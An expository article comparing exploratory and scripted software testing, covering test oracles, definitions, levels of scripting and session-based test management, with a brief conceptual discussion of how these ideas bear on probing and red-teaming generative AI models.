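# Exploratory and Scripted Software Testing, and What the Comparison Implies for Probing Generative AI Models

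## Defects, test cases and the judgement of right and wrong

Software testing means examining a program to find its defects and judge its quality. Testers mostly run the program, called the system under test, on chosen inputs and compare what it does with what it should do. They can't try every input, since even a small text editor accepts an endless variety of files, keystrokes and commands. Testing can therefore show that defects are present but cannot prove that none remain, according to ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level Syllabus* (2024), the study text of an international body that certifies testers. Testers have to pick a small number of inputs, and they have long disagreed about how to pick them.

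In scripted testing, people write tests beforehand and carry them out as written. In exploratory testing, one person learns about the program, designs tests and runs them at the same time, using each result to shape the next test. Researchers have compared the two approaches in controlled experiments on ordinary software. The comparison now also interests people who look for failures in generative AI models, because they face a similar choice between preparing a list of inputs and choosing each input based on the model's earlier answers.

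### Failures and defects

In *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing* (2014), Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues had 70 students and professionals test jEdit, an open-source text editor. The version they tested contained 25 planted faults in addition to its existing ones. One minor problem the researchers list is that saving a file adds an extra newline character, the invisible mark that ends a line, at the end of the file.

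Suppose a user saves a shopping list and later finds an empty line at the bottom. This is a failure, a wrong behaviour that someone has observed. The defect is the distinct problem behind it, presumably a mistake in the code that writes files to disk. If the user saves ten files and each gains an empty line, there are ten failures but only one defect.

ISTQB describes the usual chain of causes, in which a person makes an error, the error produces a defect, and the defect may produce a failure. Some defects cause a failure every time the faulty code runs, others only in particular circumstances, and some never do. Another jEdit problem on the researchers' list appears only in particular circumstances. The command for jumping to a line crashes if the user enters a large line number, so a tester who only jumps to line 5 or line 50 will see nothing wrong.

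Experiments that compare ways of testing count distinct defects, since otherwise a tester could raise the score by triggering the same problem repeatedly. Afzal and colleagues counted a report if they could understand it and reproduce the behaviour, and they left out repeated failures from a single fault within one session. Nobody in the experiment had to debug the program to find the faulty line of code, so the count covers problems as they appear from outside it. Deciding whether two symptoms had the same cause must have taken some judgement for faults that no one had planted.

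### A complete test case

A test case is a written test. The definition in imbus' *The software testing technical terms*, a glossary from a testing company, lists preconditions, inputs, actions, expected results and postconditions (the state in which the test should leave things). A test case for the editor's saving function could look like this:

| Part | Entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | The editor is open. The disk holds a file, colours.txt, with the words "red", "green" and "blue" on three lines and no newline after "blue". The file is 14 bytes long. | Gives every tester the same starting point, so that a different outcome points to the program and not to the set-up |
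| Steps | Open colours.txt. Put the cursor after "blue" and type the test data. Choose Save. Close the editor and look up the size of the file. | Lets someone else repeat the test in the same way |
| Data | The letter "s" | States the exact input, on which the outcome depends |
| Expected result | The file contains "red", "green" and "blues" on three lines and is 15 bytes long. | Gives the tester something to compare the outcome with |

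The sizes assume one byte per letter or line break, so twelve letters and two line breaks make 14 bytes, and the added letter makes 15. If the editor has the newline defect, the tester will find 16 bytes and mark the test as failed. A vaguer expected result, such as "the file saves correctly", would have made the test much weaker, because a tester who reopened the file and saw the right three words might well have marked the test as passed.

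A newcomer or a computer can run this test, but somebody has to spend time writing it, and it covers only one way of saving one file. Afzal and colleagues gave their scripted testers a form with much the same fields, plus columns for the test's priority, its actual result and comments.

### The oracle

An oracle is whatever a tester relies on to decide whether a behaviour is right or wrong. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues' survey of several decades of research, traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. In the test case above, the oracle is the expected result, which the test writer decided and recorded in advance.

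Judging a test result still requires a source for the right answer. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return true if a year is a leap year. A tester enters 1900 and the function returns false. To know that this is correct, the tester needs the rule that years divisible by 100 are not leap years unless they are also divisible by 400. This rule is public and short, but for most real programs the right answers are not known in advance and take a lot of work to find by hand, a difficulty that researchers call the oracle problem. The paper also points out that the choice of source affects which defects a test can catch. An oracle that takes the program's present behaviour as correct will catch later changes but miss a defect that is already there.

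Even a carefully stored verdict can mislead. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, by Cem Kaner, who coined the term exploratory testing, describes two kinds of mistake, with examples from his colleague Doug Hoffman. In a miss, the tester passes a program that has misbehaved, such as one that correctly adds 2 and 2 but takes ten hours to do it. In a false alarm, the tester fails a program that has behaved properly, as when a page does not come out of a network printer within the expected minute because another computer has just sent the printer a long document. Kaner thinks most people testing by hand would avoid both mistakes. No script can list everything that should and should not happen, so he expects an automated test to make both, as would a person who tried to follow a fully detailed script to the letter.

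Barr and colleagues define an oracle *D* mathematically, as a function that takes a record *a* of what the tester did and how the program responded, and returns true if the behaviour is acceptable. The function is partial, so it gives no verdict on some records. A single test case is an extreme example, since it gives a verdict on only one situation. The ground truth *G* is a hypothetical oracle that always gives the right verdict. *D* is sound if *D(a)* implies *G(a)*, so that everything it accepts is right, and complete if *G(a)* implies *D(a)*, so that it accepts everything that is right. A miss breaches soundness, and a false alarm breaches completeness. Barr and colleagues say that, in general, no test oracle can have both properties.

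A tester who has no recorded expected result has to judge the output on the spot, but often doesn't need to know the correct answer to do so. Kaner cites Elaine Weyuker's 1980 argument that testers mostly work with partial oracles. For example, someone who doesn't know offhand what 1.465732 times 2.74312 is can still reject an answer of 7,000,000.

Bolton (2005), in *Testing Without a Map*, gives an example of such judging. He imagines that his employer wants to know whether to use a program for designing CD covers, and he starts testing it without a specification. The main window shows the font as Arial, size 16, but the window for editing a text box shows no font name and a size of 8, although two parts of one product should agree. He presses F1, which normally opens the help file in Windows programs, and gets a one-line hint. When he does reach the help file, it describes a different program.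 He then sets the text to Comic Sans, size 26, presses OK and reopens the box. It shows Arial 16 again, although an OK button should keep the user's choices. He also seems to remember that the feature worked in an earlier version. After five minutes he is ready to advise against the program.

Bolton sorts the grounds for calling a behaviour a problem into eight kinds, extending a list by the tester James Bach. A product should be consistent with its own history, the image its maker wants to project, comparable products, claims that documents or people make about it, users' expectations, itself, its evident purpose and the law. Kaner finds the list useful for explaining to others why a behaviour is a problem, but much less useful for designing tests. His students memorised it but could not devise a check specific enough for a computer to apply. He also knows of no research showing that testers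 think this way, and he suspects that experts recognise a wrong behaviour by its similarity to cases they remember.

In the jEdit experiment, the two groups drew on much the same sources, and Afzal and colleagues gave both the same chapters of the user's guide. The scripted testers wrote expected results into their test cases, whereas the exploratory testers had a page of instructions to check, among other things, whether each function worked as the manual described and as a typical user would expect. The groups differed mainly in when they decided what counted as correct and whether they wrote it down first. The researchers caution that a text editor is simple and familiar, which suits testers who use personal experience as their oracle, and that the experiment cannot show how the approaches compare in a highly complicated field.

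Testers also do not all share one oracle. *Correct* always means correct by some standard, an objection the testing site DevelopSense raises to Howden's early description of oracles, and people hold different standards. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume a single true oracle for a software system, since one engineer's or user's oracle may differ from another's. These differences hardly matter when an editor adds a line to a file, but they matter far more when the output is advice or a joke.

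### Coverage and regression tests

Coverage is the share of a stated set of features, requirements or risks that the tests address. If the editor's manual describes 40 functions and the tests exercise 30 of them, coverage is 75 per cent, but this figure does not measure how thoroughly the tests exercise those 30.

A regression test is one that people repeat after a change to check that what worked before still works. After a programmer fixes the newline defect, rerunning the test case above confirms the fix, and rerunning the older tests for opening, closing and printing files checks whether the fix broke anything else. These tests accumulate with every release, so ISTQB recommends automating them. It also warns that the more often people repeat the same tests, the fewer new defects they find.

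### Probing generative models

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or sound in response to an input, the prompt, using patterns learned from large amounts of data. Probing it means giving it inputs in order to find harmful, false or unwanted behaviour. A person can do this by writing a prompt, reading the answer, deciding whether it is acceptable and adapting the next prompt. ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026) describes this method, which often takes 15 to 20 turns. Another model can also generate the prompts, and sometimes a further program grades the answers. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company uses both methods and combinations of them. People compare probing with software testing because both have the same parts (an input, a system under test, an output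 and an oracle) and more possible inputs than anyone can try. A benchmark, which gives every model the same fixed set of tasks, resembles a set of test cases. A person who changes the next prompt based on the last answer works much like an exploratory tester, and ISTQB has students practise exploratory testing on a language model.

Red teaming means probing a model as an adversary would, trying to make it misbehave. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), the practice comes from military war games and reached AI through cybersecurity. Many people use the term more loosely, and ISTQB also applies it to the search for harmful answers in ordinary use, such as unsafe medical advice to a well-meaning user. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that AI companies have narrowed the practice to testing systems they have already built, when its original purpose was to question a plan before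 anyone carried it out. If so, the analogy with software testing fits only the narrower practice.

The vocabulary of testing applies most easily to generative models when a right answer exists. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026), the system under test is a language model that answers questions about a decision problem, and a separate program calculates the exact answers that serve as the oracle. Few people who probe a chatbot for dangerous advice have such an oracle. Microsoft's account of its own work, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about how well current red teaming works, so evidence from ordinary software testing would be useful if it applied. That depends on what researchers found when they compared scripted and exploratory testing, and on whether those findings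 hold for generative models, which may answer the same prompt differently each time and whose answers people may judge differently.

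## What makes a test exploratory or scripted

Most testing mixes exploratory and scripted work. A tester following a test case for saving a file may stop to look into a menu that flickers, and a tester with complete freedom may still open, save and close every file in the same order. Comparing the two approaches requires a way to tell them apart, and the people who developed exploratory testing changed their minds several times about what distinguishes them.

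### How the definition changed

Kaner coined the term *exploratory testing* in the 1980s, but sources disagree about the year. *History of Definitions of ET* (Bach, 2015) lists the first known use as Kaner's 1988 book *Testing Computer Software*, and adds that Kaner dates some of the text to 1983. Other accounts give 1984. Kaner had in mind the statistician John Tukey's phrase "exploratory data analysis", according to *Exploratory Testing*, a page by James Bach on the website of his company, Satisfice.

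The 1988 book hardly defined the term. Bach's chronology quotes descriptions such as "whatever comes to mind" and "guerrilla raids". In 1995 Bach told a class that exploratory testing means learning, planning and testing at the same time. By 2003 he and Kaner were using what is still the best-known short definition, "simultaneous learning, test design and test execution".

Bach (2003), in *Exploratory Testing Explained*, compares exploratory testing to solving a jigsaw puzzle. Each glance at a piece is a small test of whether it fits. Someone may start with the border, notice a large patch of one colour and collect pieces of that colour. Nobody would write down all these comparisons before opening the box, because the solver can't know which ones will be useful until part of the picture has appeared. Bach also defines exploration as a matter of degree. Testing is exploratory *to the extent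 that* the tester controls the design of the tests while running them and uses what they reveal to design better ones.

Kaner at first wanted a stricter definition. After a workshop in 2001, he accepted Bach's fuller wording but added two conditions. Nobody may require the tester to follow particular materials or procedures, or to produce materials that would let a colleague reuse the tests or a manager review the work in detail. The second condition would exclude session-based testing, which Bach and his brother Jonathan developed in 2000, because testers design their own tests but must leave notes for a test lead to read. To make room for both views, Bach began to speak of a continuum from scripted to exploratory testing.

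A longer definition grew out of two meetings in 2006. In Kaner's version, exploratory testing is a style "that emphasizes the personal freedom and responsibility of the individual tester" to keep improving the value of the work. The tester does this by treating learning, test design, test execution and the interpretation of results as activities that support one another and run in parallel throughout the project. This definition adds interpretation to the short definition's list of activities and puts the tester's freedom first. Kaner said he could not present it as a consensus. In *Exploratory Testing 3.0*, Bach and Bolton (2015) recall that while preparing for the first meeting, all participants endorsed the short definition and then discovered that few of them agreed on what it meant.

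### Three criteria and three hard cases

Three possible criteria recur in this history: whether a written script exists, how quickly a result affects the next test, and who controls the tester's choices. They lead to the same classification in simple cases but to different ones in harder cases.

| Case | Written script? | Short loop from result to next test? | Who controls the choices? |
|---|---|---|---|
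| A tester works down a checklist, sees an odd result and leaves the list to look into it | Yes, so scripted | Yes, so exploratory | The tester, so exploratory |
| A colleague stands beside the tester and says aloud what to do next | No, so exploratory | Yes, if the colleague reacts to the results, so exploratory | The colleague, so scripted |
| A tester has no instructions but always tries the same things in the same order, out of habit | No, so exploratory | No, so scripted | The tester or the habit, so unclear |

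The existence of a document is easy to check but is weak evidence of how the testing is done. Satisfice gives an example with three numbered steps: start the browser, go to CNN.com, then test the site and report any problems. It has the form of a script but leaves nearly everything to the tester. Checklists can also leave the tester free to decide what to do. Kaner (2008) relied heavily on detailed checklists in his work as a lawyer, but had learned to use them to help him think in the moment, not as orders. A tester who abandons a checklist after an odd result is using it in the same way. A tester following the spoken instructions, by contrast, has no document but also no freedom.

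A better criterion is the length of the loop between a discovery and its effect on the testing. Michael Bolton credits this criterion to Bach in DevelopSense's *Defect Detection Efficiency*, a critique of an experiment from 2007. Bolton imagines a tester with a list of tests, each using an automated script. In a highly scripted approach, the tester runs a test, records the result and goes on to the next one. In a more exploratory approach, a tester who sees something interesting may change the data and run the test again, rewrite the automated script or drop the list. The discovery then affects the testing within minutes, whereas in a scripted project it may not do so until someone revises the test cases.

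This criterion works for the checklist and the habit. An observer can also measure it, for instance by counting the tests between a surprising result and the first test that responds to it. The spoken instructions are harder to classify, because if the colleague sees a crash and at once calls out a new step, the loop is short, yet the person at the keyboard designs nothing. In a reader comment on Bach and Bolton's article, Thomas Ponnet suggested that the colleague is then the real tester and the person at the keyboard is merely an extension of the machine. This seems right, and it explains why the short definition must also require that one person does the learning, designing and running.

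Bach and Bolton prefer the criterion of control. In their view "only agency matters", and a tester can do scripted testing without paper, a plan or tools, as long as someone or something else is in control. The spoken instructions are their example. Control can also be partial. Bach points out that if he tells a tester to open a file but doesn't say which one, he has only partly scripted the tester.

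Habit is the difficult case for this criterion. Satisfice describes a person who knows of only one food and so answers "pizza" whenever asked what to have for dinner. The answer may feel spontaneous, but a written contract to say "pizza" would have the same effect. Bach and Bolton therefore extend the word *script* to any influence on the testing that the tester does not choose, including biases, ignorance and company culture.

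James Irving, another reader, objected that biases lie behind every choice, so if biases are scripts, all testing is scripted and the word "scripted" no longer distinguishes anything. Bach agreed that nobody can make an unbiased choice, but replied that people still experience choosing, and that they can study a bias and work against it once they know about it. This answer may be enough for a teacher who wants testers to notice their habits. It is less useful to a researcher, because two testers may perform identical steps, one by choice and the other by habit, and an observer could not tell them apart. Bach himself says that his testing has the same character whether he chooses to type instead of using the mouse or does so without thinking.

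The most workable criterion for comparing approaches is a short feedback loop in which one person uses each result to choose the next test. This criterion leaves open whether a program could take the person's place. Software that probes a chatbot and picks each prompt based on the last answer has a very short loop. Satisfice would still not call this exploratory testing, because it holds that exploration requires agency, that agency involves accountability, and that nobody sues or jails a machine for its mistakes. That argument concerns who is responsible for the work and has no bearing on how many failures the software finds.

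### Five levels, from freestyle to fully scripted

Bach's continuum has no defined levels, so two people who call their testing "fairly exploratory" may mean different things. Ghazi, Petersen and colleagues (2017), in *Exploratory Testing*, divide it into five levels according to what the tester receives before starting. Each level adds to the previous one, leaving the tester less to decide. The instructions in the table apply their definitions to one task, moving files to a phone's memory card.

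| Level | What the tester receives | Instructions for the memory card |
|---|---|---|
| Freestyle | Only the thing to test | Here are a phone and a memory card. Test them. |
| High degree of exploration | One or more broad goals as well | Find out whether people can move files to the card. |
| Medium degree of exploration | Restrictions as well, such as detailed goals, priorities, risks or tools | Find out whether people can move files to the card. Try cards of different sizes and speeds. Put the card into another phone and a PC. Look out for lost data. |
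| Low degree of exploration | Steps as well, though the tester chooses the data | With the same goals, insert the card, choose some files on the phone, move them to the card, open them there and compare them with the originals. |
| Fully scripted | Steps and data | Insert the 64 GB card. Move beach.jpg and notes.txt from the phone to the card. Open both files there and compare them with the copies on the PC. |

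The table simplifies an exercise from the research, in which practitioners rewrote an existing test case at different levels of exploration. The test case covered adoptable storage, which lets a phone use a memory card as internal storage. The high-exploration version gave only the goal of verifying the feature. The medium version included an instruction to test different cards and devices and a suggestion to start from previously identified problems. The low version listed the equipment, set a high priority because data must not be lost, and gave five steps, from inserting the card to saving.

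Ghazi and colleagues say that the fully scripted level leaves no room for exploration during the test. But they define this level only by steps and data, and a tester who has both may still have to make judgements. If beach.jpg opens correctly but takes twenty seconds, the tester must decide whether this is a failure, unless the script gives an expected result that covers speed. Two fully scripted tests can therefore leave different amounts of judgement to the tester.

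The levels also describe testers' instructions, not their behaviour. A tester with freestyle instructions who tries the same three photos on every phone explores very little, while a tester with a list of steps may ignore it. In this respect the scale is a graded version of the written-script criterion and shares some of its weaknesses. Its advantage is that researchers can control exactly what instructions each group gets, which is much easier than controlling how free the testers feel.

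To evaluate the scale, Ghazi and colleagues held focus groups with 20 practitioners at four companies in Sweden: Axis Communications, Ericsson, Softhouse Consulting and Sony Mobile Communications. The participants expected the more exploratory levels to reveal more of the important and unknown defects and to need less preparation. They expected the more scripted levels to make it easier to reproduce failures and to show which requirements the tests had covered. Several thought exploration unsuitable for checking that a product meets legal requirements and standards, because a tester might easily miss one.

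These are opinions, not measurements. The participants had not worked at every one of the five levels, and the companies chose them partly for their interest in exploratory testing. One participant thought freestyle testing would probably give a newcomer a better understanding of the work, even if it took longer, while others found it easier to start with a complete script. Some suggested changing levels over the life of a product, with free exploration early on and scripts later, when the team knows which tests it will want to repeat before a release.

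### Ad hoc testing

Bach originally called exploratory testing ad hoc testing. His first conference talk about it, in 1993, was titled *The Persistence of Ad Hoc Testing*. "Ad hoc" is Latin for "to this", or for a particular purpose, but many people took it to mean careless. Bach explained in 2003 that he and like-minded testers had adopted "exploratory" to avoid this association and to begin turning unscripted testing into a teachable discipline.

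In the late 1990s he used "exploratory" for skilled unscripted testing and "ad hoc" for the unskilled kind. DevelopSense's *Where Do You Want To Go Today?* (2015) mentions "failed experiments" in clearing up the confusion between the terms, and in the same year Bach and Bolton wrote that they no longer separated them. They now regard unskilled ad hoc testing as exploratory testing, just as unskilled cooking is still cooking. Other testers still use *ad hoc* for any testing without written test cases, so it helps to ask what someone means by it.

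Research is easier to interpret without the distinction between exploratory and ad hoc testing. If only skilled work counted as exploratory, a comparison with scripted testing could not separate the effect of freedom from the effect of skill, and supporters of exploratory testing could dismiss any poor result as ad hoc testing. This problem arose in the 2007 experiment that Bolton criticised. Juha Itkonen and two colleagues, who ran the experiment, could not tell whether the exploratory testers had applied the test design principles they knew or had worked ad hoc, and thought it safer to assume the latter. Bolton objected that the researchers could have watched the testers and asked them about their methods.

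### Testing and checking

Bolton proposed another distinction in 2009, between testing and checking, which he and Bach later refined. They define checking as "the mechanistic process of verifying propositions about the product", and testing as the wider process of evaluating a product by learning about it through experience, exploration and experiment.

A check needs an observation and a rule for deciding what the observation means, and DevelopSense adds that both must be possible without a human brain. For the memory card, a program can read the size of beach.jpg before and after the move and report a problem if the size has changed. It can't decide whether size was the right thing to compare. A person watching the move may notice that the phone now shows the photo twice, or wonder what will happen if someone pulls out the card halfway through.

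Checking in this sense is part of testing, but Bach and Bolton insist that it is not a *kind* of testing. When a reader compared checking and testing to real and complex numbers, where every real number is also a complex number, Bach answered that a leg is part of a person but not a kind of person. Bach and Bolton also compare checking and testing to compiling and programming. A compiler translates a programmer's text into machine instructions, and people do not call this automated programming, although programmers once did such work by hand.

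Checking can be part of exploratory testing as well as scripted testing. People mostly use checks to confirm that a program still works after a change, but Bach and Bolton also mention automatically generated checks that run at random through a vast number of possibilities in search of anything unusual. A tester can use these checks to explore. DevelopSense's *Evolving Understanding About Exploratory Testing* (2008) likewise treats automation as separate from whether a test is exploratory or scripted, since a tester can use tools to find out something new or to repeat what is already known.

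A person who follows a script still behaves differently from a machine that runs checks. Bach and Bolton ask the reader to imagine someone who agrees to carry out a list of instructions that turns out to be impossible to finish. A machine might go on forever, but a person will eventually give up, ask for help or change the procedure, so they must have been paying attention to more than the instructions all along. Bach and Bolton call a person's attempt to do nothing but check *human checking*, and they think it never quite succeeds.

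### Is all testing exploratory?

In 2015 Bach and Bolton stopped using the term "exploratory testing" in their teaching because they had concluded that all testing is exploratory. They had already decided that exploratory and scripted testing differ in who controls the tester. They took from the sociologist Harry Collins the idea that people rely on tacit knowledge, which nobody has put into words, and that a script can therefore contain only part of what a competent tester does. A person who follows a script has to interpret it, and in doing so may notice things that its writer never thought of. If the person did nothing beyond the script, Bach and Bolton would call the work checking.

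Bolton argues in *Scripted Testing Depends on Exploratory Testing* that exploratory work comes before scripted testing and surrounds it. The person who writes the memory-card script must first find out how the phone handles cards and think about what might go wrong, and whoever runs it must interpret the results.

Bach had reached much the same conclusion in 2003, when he wrote that virtually all testing by people is exploratory to some degree. In 2015 he and Bolton began to treat exploration as the normal approach, because they had come to think that its special name made it look like an optional extra. They wanted people to see scripting as the addition, useful in some situations and harmful in others.

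Several readers tried to find exceptions. Joseph Ours asked why testing from a well-planned script should count as mere checking. Bach invited him to record five minutes of the most scripted testing he could manage and describe it moment by moment. Bach said he would then show either that the work was mechanical, and so not testing, or that Ours had done thinking that was not in the script, and so had explored. He gave much the same answer to David Gelperin, who regarded exploratory testing as one of four kinds of testing.

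Under these rules, the claim is true by definition. No recording could count against it, because Bach would classify every example either as exploration or as something other than testing. The definition can still draw attention to work that managers overlook, but it can't show that exploration finds more defects than following a script. Bach and Bolton make that separate claim from experience, writing that they found "more bugs and better bugs" when they tested without scripts. Only evidence from actual testing can settle whether this is true in general.

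Bach and Bolton believe that people who follow scripts always do something more, and researchers could find out how much more. They could record scripted testers and count the defects they report that the script's expected results didn't cover. If these made up a third of all the defects found, the script would deserve less credit than the total number of defects suggests. If there were almost none, the exploration in scripted testing would be real but have little practical importance.

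Experiments can still compare degrees and kinds of scripting, and Bach encourages people to discuss testing in those terms. DevelopSense's 2008 article lists six respects in which a test can be more exploratory:

- The same person designs the test, runs it, interprets the result and learns from it.
- These activities happen together and not at separate times.
- The tester chooses what to test, when and how.
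- Everything learned so far, including the last result, informs the next test.
- The tester is looking for new information more than for confirmation.
- The tester mostly varies the tests instead of repeating them.

A researcher could change one of these and keep the others as similar as possible. For example, two groups could receive the same list of thirty ideas for testing the memory card, but only one would be allowed to leave the list after an odd result. Any difference between the groups would then show the effect of the short loop. To study the effect of dividing the work between people, half the testers could run test cases they wrote themselves and the other half could run test cases written by a stranger.

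In the jEdit experiment by Afzal and colleagues, as in the 2007 experiment, the scripted testers wrote their own test cases. These experiments on real programs therefore changed whether tests were fixed in advance and written down, but not whether the same person designed and ran them. Bolton notes that in scripted testing the designer and the tester are typically different people. A tester who wrote the script knows why each step is there and may recognise a failure that the expected result doesn't cover, so these experiments can't show how well people test when they follow somebody else's instructions.

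Comparisons of the two approaches also depend on whether the testers followed their instructions. Bolton thinks that even a thoroughly bored person will occasionally notice something that is not in the script. If scripted testers report such defects, the defects count in favour of scripting, and if exploratory testers fall back on a fixed routine, their results are weak evidence about exploration. Two groups may therefore find similar numbers of defects because the approaches work equally well, or because the testers behaved in much the same way despite different instructions.

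## Session-based testing and what it can account for

Managers, like researchers, often have trouble finding out what exploratory testers did. A manager with 200 test cases can report that the team has run 120 and that nine failed, and can have someone run the same 200 again before the next release. Without test cases, the manager has nothing to schedule, mark as done or repeat.

Shah, Gencel and colleagues (2014), in *Towards a hybrid testing process unifying exploratory testing and scripted testing*, found this objection both in published work and in interviews with five experienced practitioners. Only four of the publications they reviewed discuss weaknesses of exploratory testing, but together those four describe it as hard to monitor, prioritise and repeat. Four of the practitioners thought managers were reluctant to adopt it for fear of losing control. The five interviewees included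 the owner of DevelopSense and the founder of Satisfice, who both teach exploratory testing, so its supporters take the problem seriously too.

Their usual reply is session-based test management, in which a manager plans and counts blocks of testing time instead of test cases. The Bach brothers pioneered it at Hewlett-Packard, according to Satisfice. In *Session-Based Test Management* (2000), Jonathan Bach recalls leading an exploratory team for a demanding client. Every day he needed to know what the team had tested, what it had found and what it should test next, but he found the testers hard to keep track of. Some gave him detailed notes, some told exciting stories about defects, and some said little more than "I tested stuff".

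### From charter to debriefing

A session begins with a charter, a short mission that defines what to investigate but not which steps to take. In the article's sample report, the charter is to analyse the View menu of a mapping program and report areas of potential risk. The tester decides which menu items to try, in what order and on which maps.

The tester then works for about 90 minutes without email, meetings or phone calls. Jonathan Bach did not enforce the length strictly, and his team called anything near 45 minutes a short session and anything near two hours a long one. He expected each tester to complete about three sessions daily, since other work took up the rest of the day.

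Testers may leave the charter to follow up an unrelated problem that looks important, as long as they report how much of the session this took. If it took nearly the whole session, the manager rewrites the charter to match the work and saves the original for another session. The records therefore describe what testers did even when they departed from the plan.

Testers take notes as they work and hand in a report called a session sheet. It contains the charter, the tester's name, the starting time, how the time was divided, any data files, the notes, the defects found and any issues, which are questions about the testing or the project. In the sample sheet, the tester was Jonathan Bach. He tried every item on the View menu but concentrated on zooming, and found that street names went missing when he zoomed in quickly. Under issues, he asked how he could know which details should appear at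 each zoom level. A manager who reads this learns that the tester lacked an oracle for part of the work, which a count of defects would not show.

Finally, the tester and the test lead hold a short debriefing about what happened, what the tester achieved, what got in the way, what remains to be done and how the tester feels about the session. The lead can ask about unclear notes, coach the tester and change the charter for the next session. New testers have a debriefing as soon as possible after each session, while experienced ones may cover several sessions at once. When the brothers tried working without debriefings, the session sheets became poor and the figures meaningless, so adopting the forms alone is likely to achieve little.

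Sessions also let a team plan work without designing the tests. Jonathan Bach's team kept a folder of session sheets that were blank except for the charter, and testers picked their next session from it. When a client asked for extra testing, he could point to the folder and ask which waiting sessions it should replace. He also gives an example estimate for a team that can complete 200 sessions in the four weeks before a release. The product has 25 major areas, and programmers deliver two new versions a week. That makes eight versions, so the team can run one session per area per version. If the manager wants some areas tested more thoroughly, the team must test others less or fit in more sessions.

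### Where the time goes

After each session, testers estimate how they divided their time among three kinds of work:

- testing, which means designing and running tests and looking for problems
- investigating and reporting behaviour that might be a defect
- setting up, which includes configuring equipment, reading manuals and writing the session sheet.

Session-based testing tracks time to find out what interrupts testing, so set-up time doesn't count if the tester sets up equipment while a test is running. An even split between testing and investigating problems therefore means the tester could have done about twice as much testing if the program had not had so many problems.

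DevelopSense's *Why Didn't You Find That Bug?* (2011) gives a simple model of how finding defects reduces the number of tests a tester can run. A test takes two minutes, and each defect takes another eight to investigate and report. In a 90-minute session, a tester who finds no defects can run 45 tests. A tester who finds eight defects, each in a separate test, spends 80 minutes on those eight tests and has time for only five more, for a total of 13. DevelopSense calls the assumptions arbitrary, and the time real defects take varies far more. But whatever the exact times, if every part of a program gets the same number of sessions, the parts with the most defects get the fewest tests.

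Jonathan Bach also measures work outside sessions. An eight-hour day has room for 5.33 sessions of 90 minutes, and he subtracts the sessions that testers complete from this maximum. In two months of data from one project, testers spent 61 per cent of their time on work outside sessions. The remaining 39 per cent amounts to about two sessions a day, one fewer than he expected. He concluded that some persistent obstacle was keeping the testers from their work, but he could not identify it from the figure.

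### An example with ten sessions

The following example uses invented numbers. Two testers, Ana and Ben, spend ten 90-minute sessions on a text editor. The times are in minutes.

| Session | Tester | Subject of the charter | Testing | Investigating defects | Setting up | Defects reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Saving | 70 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | Ana | Saving | 75 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
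| 3 | Ben | Saving | 70 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 | Ben | Saving | 75 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 5 | Ana | Search | 40 | 40 | 10 | 5 |
| 6 | Ana | Search | 30 | 50 | 10 | 6 |
| 7 | Ben | Search | 35 | 45 | 10 | 5 |
| 8 | Ben | Search | 45 | 35 | 10 | 4 |
| 9 | Ana | Printing | 20 | 10 | 60 | 1 |
| 10 | Ben | Printing | 40 | 10 | 40 | 1 |
| Total | | | 500 | 215 | 185 | 25 |

Ana and Ben ran four sessions on saving and four on search, but they spent 290 minutes testing saving and only 150 testing search, because investigating defects took up 170 minutes of the search sessions. A manager who only counted sessions would miss this difference. To give search the same 290 minutes, they would have to test it for another 140. At their average of 37.5 minutes of testing per search session, this would take about four more sessions, or fewer if programmers fix the worst defects first.

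Setting up took 100 of the 180 minutes in the printing sessions. The table doesn't show why, but the manager should learn the reason in the debriefing. If Ana and Ben had to wait for a printer that another team was using, the manager can get them their own.

Suppose the ten sessions took two testers three working days. They could in theory have completed 32 sessions in that time, so about 69 per cent of their time went on other work. Even at three sessions a day each, they would have completed 18, so the manager has a reason to ask what else they were doing.

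The table doesn't show which feature works best. Ana and Ben reported 20 defects in search and three in saving, but defects in search may be easier to see. A wrong replacement appears on the screen at once, whereas a damaged file may look normal until someone reopens it. Ben reported no defects in session 4, but he may have spent the 75 minutes testing a sound feature well, or he may have saved the same short file repeatedly.

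The minutes do not measure coverage either. The manager could work out coverage by comparing the testers' notes with the functions listed in the manual, but the figure would be only as reliable as the notes.

The manager should also be careful about comparing the two testers. Ana reported 14 defects in 235 minutes of testing and Ben 11 in 265, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the manager ranked them by these figures, both would have a reason to report every small oddity as a separate defect. Jonathan Bach warns that a persuasive tester could mislead a manager through the sheets and the debriefing, and that even honest figures may mislead if people misunderstand the categories. The testers' estimates are also rough. The three percentages on Bach's own sample sheet, 65, 25 and 20, add up to 110.

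### What a charter may contain

Managers can control a session more closely by putting more into its charter. For *Checklists to Support Test Charter Design in Exploratory Testing*, Ghazi, Garigapati and Petersen (2017) interviewed nine practitioners with three to 30 years of testing experience to find out what testers put in charters. They compiled two checklists, one of 30 factors that influence a charter's design and one of 35 things a charter may contain.

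The factors include known defects, risks, the time available and the tester's experience. The researchers suggest turning them into questions, such as whether a tester can achieve the mission within the session. The possible contents include:

- the mission and the reason for it
- the parts of the system to test, and those to leave out
- priorities and risks
- defects that people found earlier
- testing techniques and tools
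- the expected behaviour of the system, or a person who can judge it
- things the system must never do, such as send data as plain text
- conditions for deciding that the work is complete.

For the text editor, a short charter might read, "Find out how search and replace could damage a user's text." A tester could try long files, foreign alphabets, the undo command or a replacement that contains the search term. A longer charter might add that the tester should use files larger than 10 megabytes, concentrate on the Replace All button and skip the undo command. The manager would then know more exactly what the session will cover, but a tester who followed the longer charter would miss a defect that appears only when the user undoes a replacement.

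Ghazi and colleagues conclude that the more information a charter contains, the less room it leaves for exploration. This seems right for techniques, priorities and exclusions, but less so for some other items on their list. Telling testers where to store the results doesn't rule out any tests, and describing the expected behaviour may help them recognise more failures. It therefore makes sense to consider whether each item limits what the tester may try when deciding how long a charter should be.

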